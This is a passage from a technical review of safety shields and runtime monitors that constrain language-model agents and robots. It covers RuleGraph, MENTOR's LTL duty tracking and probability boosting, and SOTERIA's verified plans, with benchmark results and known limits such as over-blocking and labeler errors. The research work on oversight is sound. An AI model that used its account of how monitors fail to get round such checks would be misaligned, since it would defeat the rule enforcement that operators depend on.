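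A system that cannot complete its task can at least stop in a controlled way. If RuleGraph cannot find a plan that obeys the rules, it revises the goal, and it refuses the task if the revision changes nothing. The lunar robot ends its run either with the goal verified or in a safe hold. Both designs avoid an endless series of refusals.

### Substitutes that spoil the rest of the plan

A post-shield in reinforcement learning can replace an unsafe action with any safe one, because the agent then chooses its next action from the resulting state. A planner that has written a complete list of steps may continue to the next step without replanning.

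Suppose a robot plans to pick up a bowl of soup, walk to the table, put the bowl down and return to the kitchen. A child is standing in the way, so the shield replaces "walk to table" with "wait". If the program then executes the next step, the robot puts the soup down on the kitchen floor. Neither action breaks a safety rule, but "put the bowl down" required the robot to be at the table. In general, a substitute action preserves the plan only if the preconditions of every later step still hold.

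As with Humphrey and colleagues' drone, the solution is for the planner to replan from the actual state after any substitution. A model that chooses one skill at a time already does this, provided it receives the result of the substitute action rather than that of the action it proposed.

During planning, RuleGraph simulates each candidate plan and rejects steps whose preconditions fail, such as grabbing an object while both hands are full. When it combines plans that satisfy different rules, it writes a new plan and checks all of it, because joining two safe pieces may produce an unsafe plan.

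### Rules that tolerate some risk

The impossibility theorem of Heck and colleagues applies unchanged to language-model planners because it assumes nothing about the agent's policy. It covers both token masks and checkers that judge one skill at a time, since neither has information about what the model would do on another branch.

A language model can, however, state in advance what it will do on each branch. If its plan for the lift example is "on floor 1 be reckless, on floor 2 be careful", a checker can calculate a total risk of 0.5 and accept the plan, while rejecting one that is reckless on both floors. This avoids the theorem in the same way as the risk budgets of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues. The check works only if the planner keeps to its stated plan and the checker has the probability of each outcome, which someone would have to measure for every skill in every building.

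### Keeping track of unfinished duties

Two recent shields for tool-using agents, neither of which controls a robot, track duties the agent must eventually fulfil. Both treat the end of the task as the deadline, like the shield that removed "done" until the robot had visited the statue.

MENTOR translates a manual into LTL formulas, with a language model as the translator. Its running example is a travel policy. For a single route, the policy includes

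¬book W check

G(short → G ¬flight)

F booked

The operator W ("weak until") means that the agent may not book until it has checked the distance, so if it never checks, it may never book. The second formula forbids flights on a route once the check has shown it to be short. The third requires a booking to eventually succeed, and this duty stays open until one does.

MENTOR builds a game from the formulas, like the one for the water tank, except that this game ends when the agent calls "done". It then uses the strategy templates from *Follow the STARs* to mark calls as *unsafe* or *progressing*, where a progressing call helps to fulfil an open duty. At the start, both booking and "done" are unsafe, and checking the distance is progressing. Booking a flight becomes progressing once a check shows that the route is long enough, and "done" becomes progressing once the booking is confirmed. Calls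 with neither mark remain available, so the agent may check the distance twice.

The shield can deliver these judgements as text or change the model's probabilities directly. In the second case, it sets the probability of tokens that lead only to unsafe calls to zero. For tokens that continue a progressing call, it replaces the probability p with

p + η · b

and then rescales all the probabilities. The constant η was 0.5 in the experiments, and b starts at 1 and rises with every step on which the agent does not make the call.

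Suppose each call is one token and the agent assigns a probability of 0.8 to checking the distance again and 0.2 to booking. The first boost raises the probability of booking to 0.7/1.5 ≈ 0.47, the second to 0.60 and the third to 0.68. The chance that the agent has still not booked after three steps is 7%, compared with 51% without the boosts. The shield makes delay less likely with each boost but sets no fixed deadline.

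MENTOR does not guarantee that the agent fulfils its duties. In the main benchmark, agents could make up to 40 calls, and the shield stopped blocking "done" after 25 calls, even if a duty was still unfulfilled. Without such a limit, one impossible or mistranslated duty would prevent the agent from finishing before it ran out of calls.

The next table gives results for GPT-5.4 mini, with five runs per task and the shield's advice as text.

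| Domain | All five runs succeed, no shield | All five runs succeed, MENTOR | At least one succeeds, no shield | At least one succeeds, MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 62% | 77% | 81% | 85% |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 49% | 63% | 95% | 86% |
| Retail | 21% | 40% | 61% | 63% |
| Airline | 34% | 61% | 73% | 70% |

The shield made the agent much more consistent but hardly increased the number of tasks it could complete. That number fell in two domains, which may be a sign of over-blocking, but differences this small could be due to chance.

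MENTOR also shows how much a shield depends on grounding, even without a camera. A second language model, the labeler, turns the task description and free-text tool outputs into facts. In Sneaky Sasquatch, an agent running on Qwen3 succeeded in all three runs on 80% of tasks with GPT-4.1 as the labeler, but on only 2% to 7% with any of five open-weight models that had no special training. Without a shield, the same agent succeeded in all five runs, a stricter test, on 33% of tasks, so a shield with a poor labeler was worse than no shield. The model that wrote the formulas also mattered. In Operations, the same agent succeeded in all three runs on 64% of tasks with formulas from Claude Opus 5 and 34% with formulas from Qwen3.8.

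### Checking the whole plan first

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) requires the agent to write a branching plan before it calls any tool. Each tool has a contract that states what must be true before a call and what will be true afterwards. A theorem prover then checks that every call satisfies its contract, that the plan cannot get stuck, and that every path through it obeys the policy.

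In one example, an agent writes a plan to look up an airline reservation and cancel it if the customer booked within the last 24 hours. The policy also requires checking whether the passenger has already flown part of the trip. The plan omits this check, so the verifier rejects it. The agent can then correct the plan before it does anything to the reservation.

Soteria can check duties in the same way. One policy requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. A monitor that checks one call at a time can block a write but cannot make the agent read the file later. Soteria verifies that every successful path includes this read, and checks again for unfinished duties at the end of the run.

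The agent may still depart from its plan, so a monitor checks each call and blocks any that would break a rule. A list of the plan's remaining steps, which gets shorter as results arrive, shows the agent where to continue after a block. The agent can also choose a safe call outside the plan.

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks with four language models and found no rule violations. As with the Safety Chip, this result follows largely from the design. The researchers also corrected and added rules while auditing the results. The share of tasks that the agent completed without breaking a rule is more informative. With Claude Opus 4.6, it was 88.0% on airline tasks, compared with 56.0% for the best competing method, and 90.4% on retail tasks, compared with 46.5%.

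On a third benchmark, Toolathlon, which has long office-style tasks, Soteria completed 18.6% of tasks with Claude Opus 4.6. The agent without a shield completed 30.2% of tasks, but only 11.6% of all tasks without a violation. Soteria therefore raised rule-abiding success by 7 points and lowered total completion by 11.6 points. The published rates do not show whether the lost tasks could have been completed without breaking a rule.

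Both methods would be harder to apply to a robot. When a shield refuses a booking call, the reservation stays as it was, and a successful call usually returns a clear confirmation. A robot has to judge from its camera whether the towel is on the rack. If it wrongly concludes that the towel is there, the shield closes the duty while the towel lies on the floor. If it wrongly concludes that the towel isn't there, the shield refuses "done" and the robot keeps trying to hang it.

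Contracts for physical skills would also have to allow for failure, because Soteria aborts a run if a tool's result contradicts its contract. If a contract stated that every grasp succeeds but 5% of grasps failed, a plan with 20 grasps would abort 64% of the time. A more accurate contract would state that either the robot is holding the cup or the cup is still on the table, and the plan would need a branch for each case.

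### Can a planner that reads refusals lose less than a learner?

A language-model planner can read why a shield blocked an action and try something else on the next step, whereas a reinforcement-learning agent whose actions the shield silently replaces has to learn from many rewards that an action no longer works. A family can also add a rule, and the planner can work with it the same day without retraining.

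Soteria's results offer some support. On the airline tasks, He and colleagues turned on the runtime monitor after the other components were in place. The share of tasks completed, including those with violations, then rose from 54% to 60% with GPT-5.4 mini and stayed at 62% with Gemini 3 Flash. Blocking unsafe calls did not measurably reduce completion for these agents, although a loss of a few points could easily go undetected in a benchmark of 50 tasks.

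The advantage of written advice over silent intervention depends on how well the language model uses what it reads. In MENTOR's tests, the small model Llama 3.1 sometimes kept repeating blocked calls despite the advice. In Sneaky Sasquatch, it succeeded in all five runs on 9% of tasks with written advice and on 42% with silent intervention, in which the shield changed its probabilities directly. Gemma 4, another small model, did better with written advice, at 79% against 65%.

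The comparison also depends on how long the robot works under the same rule. Suppose a learner needs 500 practice episodes to adapt to a new rule and has no further delays, while a planner needs no practice but takes 10% longer on each task because of refusals and replanning. The planner is ahead for the first 5,000 tasks and behind after that. It would probably never fall behind in a home where the rules change every month, but the learner could overtake it within weeks in a warehouse that repeats one job all day. The studies of language-model shields described here did not include a learning agent on the same tasks, so the break-even point is unknown.
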